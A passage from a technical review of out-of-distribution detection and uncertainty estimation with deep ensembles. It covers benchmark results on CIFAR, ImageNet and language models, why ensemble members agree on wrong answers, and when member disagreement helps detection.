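The nearest-neighbour detector needs only one network and scores an image by the distance from its features to those of the k-th closest training image. It detects OOD images nearly as well as the confidence of a five-network ensemble on CIFAR-10, and better on the far-OOD images of CIFAR-100. Changing how the network is trained can help more. LogitNorm, which stops a network from lowering its training loss just by making its logits larger, scores 0.923 on near-OOD images and 0.967 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10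 with a single network. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, though, the ensemble beats all the single networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without outlier images, the best of which scored 0.811.

Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on a collection of unrelated images. It works best when those images resemble the OOD test images, and Zhang and colleagues note that their training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. This helps explain why the method does well on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images but not on its far-OOD ones.

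Ensembling can improve a detector that is already good. Dereka and colleagues averaged five networks trained with outlier exposure, which raised the CIFAR-10 scores from 0.948 to 0.962 and from 0.960 to 0.975, and the CIFAR-100 scores from 0.883 to 0.896 and from 0.814 to 0.845. So users with enough resources can combine a better training method with averaging several networks.

The results on the full ImageNet look much worse for ensembles. Using confidence, the ensemble scored 0.750 on near inputs and 0.827 on far ones, below a single network's 0.760 and 0.852. ASH, a method that prunes a single network's internal activations before computing the score, reached 0.782 and 0.957. However, this was probably not a deep ensemble in the usual sense, because its members probably all started from the same weights. Dereka and colleagues trained them for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, which is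 OpenOOD's recipe for fine-tuning an existing network. Averaging the members lowered the error rate only from 25.4% to 24.8%. The result is therefore weak evidence about separately trained ImageNet networks.

### What diversified ensembles add

Dereka and colleagues wanted members that look at different parts of an image. A saliency map marks the regions that most influence a network's prediction. Their method, SDDE, trains all the members together and adds a penalty for similar maps:

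loss = average classification loss + λ × average similarity between members' maps

If one member recognises cats by their ears, the penalty makes another more likely to use the tail or the paws. It should then be less likely that both members classify an unknown animal with cat-like ears as a cat.

The reported results suggest that SDDE detects both near and far out-of-distribution inputs better than a plain ensemble. On CIFAR-100, for example, SDDE scored 0.837 on near inputs and 0.824 on far ones, compared with 0.826 and 0.806 for the plain ensemble. But the comparison changes both the ensemble and the detection measure, because Dereka and colleagues used the largest average logit for SDDE and confidence for the plain ensemble. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits contain information about overall size that confidence discards.

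On the photograph datasets, most of SDDE's advantage disappeared when the plain ensemble used the logit score, which needs no retraining. SDDE's remaining lead was 0.2 points on both CIFAR-10 groups, 0.3 to 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and at most 0.2 on ImageNet. The gap was larger on MNIST, where near-OOD AUROC was 0.935 for the plain ensemble and 0.962 for SDDE.

Ensembles can also be made more varied by using Bayesian networks as members, so that the ensemble averages over several sets of weights around each solution. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares such ensembles with plain ones. Small Bayesian ensembles did better at OOD detection and on familiar data. With 10 or 20 members, they were still better at detection but worse on familiar data. The best Bayesian method varied with the dataset and architecture.

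### Where the improvement comes from

Kim and colleagues built their near-OOD test from CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes, one of which contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. They trained on two classes from each group and treated the other three as unknown. An ensemble of five models raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.722 to 0.755. The gains on far-OOD images were often larger, from 0.749 to 0.814 on house numbers and from 0.707 to 0.775 on textures. In a similar test with ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.775 to 0.791.

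To explain the near-OOD gain, they plotted the average probability each model gave each known class over all images of an unknown class. For near-OOD classes, the ensemble's plot looked much like the single network's. They concluded that an ensemble improves detection by raising its confidence on familiar inputs rather than lowering it on near-OOD ones.

This can't be literally true of an ensemble and its own members, because averaging never raises confidence above the members' average, even on familiar images. The plots also could not have shown a fall in confidence on near-OOD images. Suppose two members classify two photographs of wolves as "dog" or "cat":

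| | First member, "dog" | Second member, "dog" | Ensemble, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second photograph | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average over both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ensemble's confidence is 0.5 on each photograph, down from 0.9 for each member, but the averages in the last row are identical. They always are, because averaging over the images first gives the same result as averaging over the members first.

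A weaker version of their explanation is more plausible. Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence more on unknown images than on familiar ones, where the members mostly agree. If the members also often agree on near-OOD images, averaging does little to improve detection of those images. Kim and colleagues did find that their ImageNet ensemble was slightly more confident on near-OOD images than on the familiar images it misclassified.

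### When a blurred dog counts as familiar

The OpenOOD tests described so far use ordinary test photographs as the familiar images. Real cameras also produce blurred photographs of known classes, and there are two conflicting views of how a model should treat them. Ovadia and colleagues want confidence to fall with accuracy, so a model should be less confident about a blurred photograph of a dog than a sharp one. In full-spectrum detection, the blurred photograph should still count as familiar, so a detector that flags it makes a mistake.

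Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on sharp photos of dogs and 60% confident on blurred ones, and its accuracy matches its confidence on each. It is 70% confident on photos of wolves, which are not among its classes. If the in-distribution set contains only sharp dog photos, confidence separates them perfectly from the wolves and the AUROC is 1. If half the set is blurred, that half ranks below the wolves and the AUROC drops to 0.5, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated on dogs.

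Lowering the confidence on wolves to 50% would satisfy both goals here. But if heavier blur cut accuracy to 30%, the confidence on wolves would have to fall below 30%, which is impossible for a classifier with two classes. It seems better to use two numbers, one for how likely the predicted label is to be right and one for whether the image belongs to a known class.

Zhang and colleagues measured how dataset shift affects OOD detection by adding 10,000 corrupted images, a set of artistic renditions, and a newly collected test set to ImageNet's in-distribution test set. With confidence as the score, a single network's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images. Most of the detectors they tested lost more than 10 points on the near-OOD images. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups and then into classes, lost the least, falling from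 0.729 to 0.662.

Data augmentation improved near-OOD detection. The best score, 0.697, came from a network trained on heavily altered copies of the training images, with a detector that compares each image's features to a typical pattern for its predicted class. The same detector scored 0.612 on an ordinary network.

All these figures are for single networks. An ensemble that becomes appropriately less confident on blurred dogs would have the same problem, unless its confidence on wolves fell even further.

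Kim and colleagues instead treat every misclassified image as unknown, even if its true class is a known one. Low confidence is then correct for a blurred dog that the model classifies as a cat. This fits the aims of Ovadia and colleagues. Under this definition, the ensemble scored best overall on both the CIFAR and ImageNet tests, partly because it made fewer mistakes. However, these tests did not include blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs.

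### Pretrained vision models

Large pretrained networks raised the standard for near-OOD detection. In 2021, Fort and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has thousands of categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.962 with a Mahalanobis score and 0.921 even with plain confidence, compared with a previous best of about 0.85.

This is close to human performance. One of the researchers tried the reverse task, picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mix of the two datasets, and scored 0.959. That version is easier for a person, who has to remember ten classes instead of a hundred.

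The comparison with networks trained from scratch isn't quite fair, because ImageNet-21k covers many everyday animals and vehicles. The network wasn't fine-tuned on CIFAR-10's classes, but its pretraining had probably included most of them. Pretraining also wasn't enough by itself, since a 50-layer residual network pretrained on the same collection scored only 0.817.

Places365 was harder for the transformer than CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.940, although OpenOOD v1.5 classes it as far-OOD.

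Later results give stronger evidence for pretraining on large and varied data than for using transformers. Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers over residual networks when both were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But when they trained a single output layer on top of DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a large image collection without labels, it beat an ordinary ImageNet transformer in all their detection tests. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, was much better on far-OOD images but gave mixed results on near-OOD ones.

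It's less clear whether to fine-tune such models. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score beat the other pretrained vision models by a large margin, but that fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, however, fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 helped a lot. When they gave the detector one example image from each unknown class, the AUROC was 0.987 with fine-tuning and 0.887 without.

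*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that detectors applied to an already trained classifier now handle far-OOD inputs very well but still do worse on near-OOD inputs, and that detectors relying on one score usually improve on one kind of input by getting worse on the other.

The detector in *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores the features of the test images that look most out-of-distribution, and treats later images that resemble them as likely to be out-of-distribution too. Using a single network trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.936 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.806 for the plain ensemble. On near-OOD images it scored slightly lower than the ensemble, 0.821 against 0.826. Unlike the ensemble, it has the advantage of learning from the unlabelled test images as they arrive.

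*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several detection scores rather than separately trained networks. It reports better results than existing detectors on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

### Whether ensembling still helps a pretrained model

Fort and colleagues tested only single models, and direct tests of ensembles of large pretrained networks are scarce. The closest evidence comes from *Perturb and Correct*, which makes an ensemble from one trained network. The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that its outputs on a sample of familiar images stay almost the same. Repeating this with different random changes produces ensemble members that should agree on familiar images but may differ on unfamiliar ones.

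On CIFAR-10, this ensemble scored 0.916 on near out-of-distribution inputs and 0.951 on far ones, slightly better than the five separately trained networks in the same study. It took at most about 100 seconds to build, compared with more than two hours to train one network, but every member still has to run at prediction time.

The second test used a vision transformer already trained for ImageNet:

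| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Random changes without refitting | 0.725 | 0.844 |
| Ensemble of 20 refitted copies | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| Single network, Mahalanobis score | 0.788 | 0.926 |

The ensemble detected out-of-distribution (OOD) images better than the single network's own confidence did. A Mahalanobis score on the single network outperformed both, especially on far-OOD images, and needed only one run per image. The ensemble also lowered expected calibration error on familiar images from 0.091 to 0.054, but lost about a quarter of a point of accuracy.

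This suggests trying a distance score on the pretrained network before building an ensemble if the only goal is to flag unknown classes. Real deep ensembles might still help, because the 20 copies all came from one network and could make the same mistakes. A better test would pretrain several networks separately and combine their Mahalanobis scores, though few users have the resources to do that.

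## Whether disagreement between members signals an unfamiliar input

*Perturb and Correct* assumes, like ordinary deep ensembles, that training constrains the members' predictions where there are examples and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Members can also agree for other reasons, such as the smoothing in the graph networks of Vieira and colleagues.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) describes how an ideal ensemble would behave. On a clear photograph of a cat, every member is confident and they agree. On a familiar but ambiguous photograph, every member is unsure in the same way, so they still agree. As inputs move away from the training data, the members' predictions spread further apart. Mutual information would then be low on both kinds of familiar photograph and high on unfamiliar ones. Total entropy is high on both ambiguous and unfamiliar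 photographs, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Even if ensemble members disagree more on shifted or unfamiliar data, it doesn't follow that their disagreement adds information beyond the average uncertainty of the individual members.

Suppose every photograph is either easy or hard. Easy ones have an average member uncertainty of 0.05 and a disagreement of 0.01, while hard ones have 0.40 and 0.10. If 10% of familiar photographs and 40% of shifted ones are hard, the average disagreement is 0.019 on familiar data and 0.046 on shifted data. The average more than doubles because more of the shifted photographs are hard, but a hard photograph has the same disagreement in either set. In this example, disagreement therefore adds nothing to what the average member uncertainty already shows about whether a photograph is shifted.

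### Disagreement at a fixed level of uncertainty

Abe and colleagues compared the predictions of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ensembles on familiar photographs with those on newly collected and corrupted ones. The variance between members tended to be higher on the shifted data, which is consistent with the claim that disagreement signals an unfamiliar input.

To test the second claim, they estimated the expected disagreement at each level of average member uncertainty, with one curve for familiar data and another for shifted data. The curves nearly coincided, and in the main examples the areas under them differed by about 1%. Measuring disagreement by mutual information instead of variance gave the same result. Disagreement rose under shift because the members were individually less sure, which also raises disagreement on familiar photographs.

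One exception was an ensemble of DenseNets whose members disagreed considerably more than expected under the strongest Gaussian noise. But such exceptions didn't recur consistently across architectures or corruptions, and many of the other differences were no larger than chance would produce.

Abe and colleagues contrast this with exact Bayesian inference, using a Gaussian process on a one-dimensional toy problem. They drew 25 training points between 0 and 5, with noise variance sin²(x) + 0.01, and made predictions from −5 to 5. Below 0, where there were no training points, the model's uncertainty about the underlying function was much higher than between 0 and 5, even when comparing inputs with the same noise variance. They conclude that ensemble members should not be interpreted as true samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over models given the data.

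The toy example shows the pattern the intuition predicts, but it is an easy case. The Gaussian process has a separate noise term that doesn't grow when data are missing, whereas a classifier's members can each make less confident predictions on an unfamiliar photograph. Half the toy inputs also lie outside the range of the training data, while the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets contain the same kinds of photograph as the originals. Exact Bayesian inference might not show much difference on the new test sets either.

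### Five networks and nine sets of unknown classes

Disagreement between members should be more likely to signal an unfamiliar input when the input comes from an unknown class. Xia and Bouganis trained five 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes, and tested them on nine out-of-distribution datasets. These ranged from similar ImageNet classes to textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

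Besides entropy, they used the energy score, which they compute from a network's logits z:

energy = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Higher energy marks an input as more suspicious. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.4, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 have an energy of −12.4, although both sets give the same probabilities. Like the largest-logit score, energy therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which helps detect unfamiliar images if networks produce larger logits on familiar ones.

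The table gives FPR@95 in percent, where lower is better. iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs.

| Score | Mean of nine datasets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 62.1 | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Single network, energy | 47.7 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 58.0 | 80.9 | 57.2 |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 57.5 | 80.4 | 52.3 |
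| Ensemble, mutual information | 78.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 43.4 | 80.5 | 40.1 |

Mutual information, the only score here that measures disagreement alone, did worst in every column, behind even the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist it missed nine tenths of the OOD photographs. The gap is smaller by AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Mutual information averaged 0.835, compared with 0.860 for single-network entropy and 0.881 for average member entropy.

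Adding disagreement to the average member entropy didn't reliably help either. The entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the average member entropy plus mutual information, had almost the same mean FPR@95 as the average member entropy alone. On iNaturalist it was about 5 points worse.

The choice of score mattered more than the use of an ensemble. Switching a single network from entropy to energy cut the mean FPR@95 by 14 points, while averaging the entropies of five networks cut it by less than 5. No score did well on the similar ImageNet classes.

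### Why unsure members can't disagree much

Members that are each very unsure can't disagree much, because the total entropy can't exceed ln K for K classes. Strong disagreement requires members to be confident in different answers.

An example with two classes shows how this spoils detection. Take a wolf, which belongs to neither class, and a real cat that looks rather like a dog. Two members give these probabilities for "cat":

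| Photograph | Members | Average member entropy | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Dog-like cat | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Both entropies are higher for the wolf, the unfamiliar input, than for the cat. Mutual information is far higher for the cat, because the members are too unsure about the wolf to disagree much. Xia and Bouganis explain that mutual information fails because it subtracts average entropy, which is itself higher for unfamiliar inputs.

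Their plots support this explanation. The OOD images with high average member entropy had low mutual information. At a given average member entropy, mutual information was about the same on familiar and OOD images, so Abe and colleagues' finding seems to extend from covariate shift to unknown classes. Texture images were a partial exception, with slightly higher mutual information than familiar images at the same average member entropy. The entropy of the averaged prediction also detected them better than the average member entropy did.

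Mutual information has a second upper limit, ln M, where M is the number of members. For five members that is 1.61 nats, however many classes there are. Once all five confidently choose different classes, a more unfamiliar input can't score any higher. *Position* (2026), which argues that predictive uncertainty can't fully represent what a model doesn't know, attributes poor OOD detection to this limit. It probably wasn't the main problem for Xia and Bouganis, because the mutual information of their most uncertain OOD images was low.

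*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that disagreement between members reflects uncertainty about which class label is right, whereas OOD detection requires determining whether the input belongs to any of the classes at all. With more training data, the posterior narrows and the disagreement shrinks. Training on more photographs of cats and dogs would therefore reduce the members' disagreement about a wolf, even though the wolf would still be OOD.

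The objection is strongest for simple models with few parameters, which the data can determine completely. A flexible model can stay uncertain away from its data. The Gaussian process in the toy example would still have very uncertain predictions at −5 after a million noisy observations between 0 and 5. Still, an ensemble's members are not trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so any disagreement on such inputs is a by-product.

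### An ensemble as several averaged detectors

Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks because each member is itself a detector and the members make different detection errors, rather than because disagreement signals an unfamiliar input. One network may be suitably unsure about a wolf but too confident about a fox, and another the reverse. Averaging their scores reduces both errors, just as averaging predictions reduces classification errors.

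They support this with an inequality. Rescale each member's score to a probability sₘ that the input is OOD. For an OOD input,

−ln( (1/M) Σₘ sₘ ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−ln sₘ)

so the averaged detector's NLL is never worse than the members' average. If two members give a wolf probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their NLLs are 0.11 and 1.20, with an average of 0.65. The averaged probability is 0.6 and its NLL is 0.51. The same inequality holds for familiar inputs, with 1 − sₘ in place of sₘ.

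This guarantee is fairly weak because it covers NLL but not AUROC or FPR@95, and it compares the ensemble only with its average member. However, if the explanation is right, averaging should also improve other detection scores, and it did improve the energy score, from 47.7% to 43.4%.

For this to work, the members still have to miss different OOD images. They can do so even if they don't disagree much about the label of any of those images.

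### When the members are confidently wrong

Mutual information beat every other score on one of the nine datasets, ImageNet-O, which consists of photographs of unknown classes that a trained residual network had classified with high confidence. This selection puts entropy at a disadvantage, and single networks scored with entropy had an FPR@95 of 80%. Xia and Bouganis suspect that the individual members were more confident on these images, which allowed more disagreement between them.

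Selecting photographs that fooled one network probably helped too, because a separately trained network may not make the same mistake. Photographs that fooled several networks in the same way would be a harder test, and mutual information might well fail to identify them as unfamiliar.

Xia and Bouganis point to a similar finding in machine translation. Some translation models copy an unfamiliar input with high confidence instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement detected this failure.

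Other work favours mutual information more generally. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that, for a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, average mutual information was 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones. It calls mutual information a more informative score than entropy for this task. The ratio confirms that disagreement rises on unfamiliar images, but it can't establish that mutual information is more informative than entropy, because the example with easy and hard photographs had a ratio of 2.4 and no added information. The preference for mutual information also conflicts with the ImageNet-200 results, so which score is better may depend on the dataset.

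Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), who mainly study how to measure uncertainty for different tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, also found that mutual information was best for OOD detection. Every proper score yields its own measure of disagreement, with NLL giving mutual information and the Brier score giving the variance. They also derive one from the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right. This measure is zero whenever all members favour the same class. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the zero-one disagreement is zero but the mutual information is 0.12.

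*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports the same preference on ImageNet and Food101, a collection of food photographs, in tables that compare only measures of disagreement. These results are useful to someone who has already decided to use disagreement, but they don't test Xia and Bouganis's objection that average member entropy does better than the best of these measures.

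### Tests on language models

Disagreement between members looks more useful in language models than in image classifiers. A photograph usually has one clear label, so high entropy in a classifier's prediction is a sign of a problem. But a sentence can often continue in many reasonable ways, and then even a perfect language model should have high entropy over the next word. Entropy is therefore a poor guide to gaps in what the model has learned, so disagreement can add more information.

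Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this on groups of two or three models of similar size. Because the true probabilities of the next word are unknown, they measured each small model's error as the distance between its predictions and a larger model's. They checked how well two signals predicted this error at 1,280 places in recent web text. The table shows R², the share of the variation in error that each signal explains, at the largest size in each family.

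| Model family | One model's entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.265 | 0.351 |
| DataDecide | 0.127 | 0.273 |
| Qwen | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Delphi | 0.116 | 0.347 |

Disagreement was the better predictor in all four families. The Qwen result is the least relevant to deep ensembles because each pair combined a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model instead of two training runs of the same design. The larger reference model was also a Qwen2.5 model, so differences between the generations could have raised both the disagreement and the measured error.

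The result didn't hold for the small character-level language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, where entropy predicted errors better at every size. The comparison also used one model's entropy, not the average over the members, and tested whether disagreement predicts errors on ordinary text. They found that DataDecide models disagreed more on unfamiliar text (chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and computer-checked proofs) than on web text. They didn't hold average uncertainty fixed, so this supports only the first claim.

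Their other finding limits how much disagreement can reveal in any language model. A model's loss above the unavoidable minimum splits exactly into two parts:

average member loss − minimum = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − minimum)

The first part on the right measures the members' disagreement. If the ensemble averages log probabilities, as theirs did, this part depends only on the predictions. The second part is the error that remains after averaging, which disagreement doesn't reveal. If the members' average loss is 0.50, the ensemble's is 0.48 and the minimum is 0.40, disagreement accounts for only a fifth of the avoidable loss (0.02 of 0.10).

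Disagreement falls by roughly 24 to 37% for every tenfold increase in model size in the public families. The remaining error falls faster, so disagreement reveals a larger share of it as models grow. Extrapolating to models with a trillion parameters still gives a share of only 17 to 33%. These figures depend on an estimate of the unavoidable minimum error, whose true value is unknown.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, looked at whole answers. A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers differ. This fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore also compared its answers with those of other companies' models:

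disagreement = average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity to the other models' answers

If a model gives the same answer every time, its similarity to itself is 1. If its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, the disagreement is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. This difference faded among answers on which the model was less consistent. As on ImageNet-O, disagreement helped where the individual model's uncertainty was low.

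This is good evidence for the second claim, though not for using disagreement alone. Hamidieh and colleagues let the models decline the questions they were most uncertain about, then measured the errors on the rest, averaged over all rates of declining. Disagreement alone did worse than the model's own inconsistency on seven of the ten tasks, but the sum of the two did best on all ten. They also tested two older commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The sum raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

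Disagreement worked best for questions with one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, and the method then wrongly counts this difference as uncertainty. The models also came from different companies and had different training data, so they vary more than the members of a deep ensemble. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the method would underestimate uncertainty if the models had similar training data or biases.

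### Agreement over a whole dataset

Agreement between models can reveal a lot about a whole dataset even if it reveals little about a single input. In the earlier example of two networks that make independent mistakes on photographs of cats and dogs, the networks agree on 68% of photographs if each is right 80% of the time. If blur lowers their accuracy to 65%, they agree on 54.5%. A user could detect the drop without any labels by counting agreements over a few thousand photographs. This requires only that disagreement rises as accuracy falls, whether or not average confidence would also have shown the drop.

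Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy on unlabelled shifted data in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. One method predicts a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with other models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true accuracy, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. They call all these datasets "out-of-distribution", but the labels are known classes, so the shift is covariate shift or a change in how common each group is.

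| Shifted data | Rank correlation using agreement |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.991 |
| ObjectNet, objects from unusual angles | 0.973 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a network misclassified them | 0.197 |
| CheXpert, the worst-performing group of chest X-ray patients | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from other hospitals | −0.637 |

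Agreement gave a rank correlation above 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets. Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold method, which needs only one model, did so on 19. These correlations measure how well each method ranks models within a dataset. They show that agreement can help a user choose between models for a new hospital, but not that it can be used to identify which of two hospitals is less like the training data.

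A negative correlation means that models that agreed more with the others tended to be less accurate. This can happen when models share a mistake. Yu and colleagues give the example of a set of celebrity photographs in which most of the blond people are women. Networks trained on it tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. The more consistently the networks use gender to predict hair color, the more they agree about blond men and the more often they are wrong.

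## Why members agree on wrong answers, and ways to make them disagree

The members of a standard deep ensemble share an architecture, a dataset, a training method and often a pretrained network. Any of these can lead all the members to make the same confident mistake.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and the logits are linear functions of the input within each region.

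A classifier with a single input x shows what this does far from the data. Suppose the training dogs lie between −2 and −1 and the training cats between 1 and 2. In three ensemble members, the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by

z(x) = 2x − s × ReLU(x − 2)

with s = 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The members are identical up to x = 2, so they fit the training data equally well. Beyond x = 2 there are no data, and s alone sets the slope. The table gives each member's probability for "cat".

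| Member | x = 2 | x = 10 | x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.98 | 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |
| s = 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | above 0.99999 |
| s = 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |

Two members give "cat" an ever higher probability, and the third ends up giving "dog" a probability almost as high. None of them stays at an intermediate probability, because a sloping line rises or falls without limit.

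*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens with any number of inputs and classes. When an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, its path cannot re-enter a region it has left, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so the path eventually stays in one. There, the logit of class k is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The logit with the largest slope increasingly exceeds the others, so the probability of its class tends to 1. The proof covers almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same vₖ in a region. Temperature scaling only postpones the effect, because dividing the logits by T leaves the slopes unequal.

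Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until a network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and the network still had over 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to ensembles. Under a similar condition on the slopes, the ensemble's variance, entropy and mutual information all approach fixed values as one input feature grows without limit. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. A fixed value may still be high enough to detect them, depending on slopes that no training example constrains. In the example, the members with s = 1 and s = 2.5 become certain of different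 classes, so their mutual information approaches its maximum of 0.69. For s = 1 and s = 1.5, it approaches zero.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class stops confidence in the known classes from growing without limit on very distant inputs. But a photograph of a fox is not far from photographs of cats and dogs in this sense, so the members' agreement on the fox needs another explanation.

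### Members that learn the same shortcut

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which an easy feature and a harder one both predict the label perfectly. In one, each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a vehicle, and zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. The networks learned to use only the digit, since shuffling the digits between images after training reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect.

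A network that relies only on the digit is confident when shown a zero above a truck, even though the truck half of the image points to a different answer. Ensembling did not help, because separately trained members learned the same boundary and made mistakes on the same inputs. When every member relies on the digit, they all agree on this image.

These datasets are extreme, since real shortcuts rarely work every time. However, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) finds that networks trained on real photographs also depend on only a few directions in the input. In *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), a single network had 80.3% accuracy on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, and averaging two networks raised this only to 80.9%. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue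 to the kind of bird, one network scored 86.0% and two scored 85.8%. Two networks make a small ensemble, but the results are what we would expect if both rely on the same clues.

### Measured rates of agreement

Members built on the same pretrained network also all miss whatever that network fails to represent. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues froze all but the last two layers of a large pretrained vision transformer and trained those two layers five times on ImageNet from different random starts. They then counted how many different classes the five members predicted for each image.

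The five members predicted an average of 1.05 different classes per image on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and only 1.23 on OpenImage-O, whose images belong to none of the known classes. Any disagreement means at least two classes for that image, so all five members must have given the same wrong answer on at least 77% of the OpenImage-O images. Fully separate networks would probably agree less often.

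The members sometimes agreed with low confidence. Their averaged confidence separated the unknown images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.589 for a score that counts distinct predictions.

Pagliardini and colleagues provide evidence that networks can agree confidently even when they share no frozen layers. They trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-100. For many of these images, the ensemble's average probability for one class was above 0.9. An average that high requires each of the four networks to give the class a probability above 0.6, so all four had chosen the same class. The paper shows these results in a histogram and doesn't report the exact share of images above 0.9.

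### Larger models disagree less

Kirsch calls the loss of disagreement in larger models "epistemic uncertainty collapse". He first demonstrated it by training 24 networks on CIFAR-10, dividing them into equal groups, and treating each group's average as one member. As he increased the group size from one network to twelve, mutual information on photographs of house numbers shrank, and its AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly fell.

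This happens because averaging reduces variance. If the predictions of single networks have a variance of 0.08, the averages of groups of four have a variance of 0.02. The rest of the disagreement is between networks in the same group, so comparing the group averages doesn't show it.

If a large network works internally like an ensemble, as Kirsch suspects, ensembles of wider networks should show the same decline. He found it in ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST digits. Widening the members reduced their disagreement, measured by mutual information, on both digits and pictures of clothing, at similar accuracy. Yet disagreement still separated clothing from digits well, and the AUROC rose slightly. A threshold chosen to flag unfamiliar inputs with narrow networks would therefore miss more of them with wide ones, but a newly fitted threshold might work. Kirsch also cites a similar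 experiment on CIFAR-10 in which detection became significantly worse.

He recovered some of the hidden disagreement by training ten masks, each selecting a different part of one wide MNIST network, and treating the parts as ensemble members. Their mutual information nearly matched that of a real ensemble of equally wide networks, but their combined entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy.

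Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same decline in disagreement as language models grew.

### Giving each member a random prior

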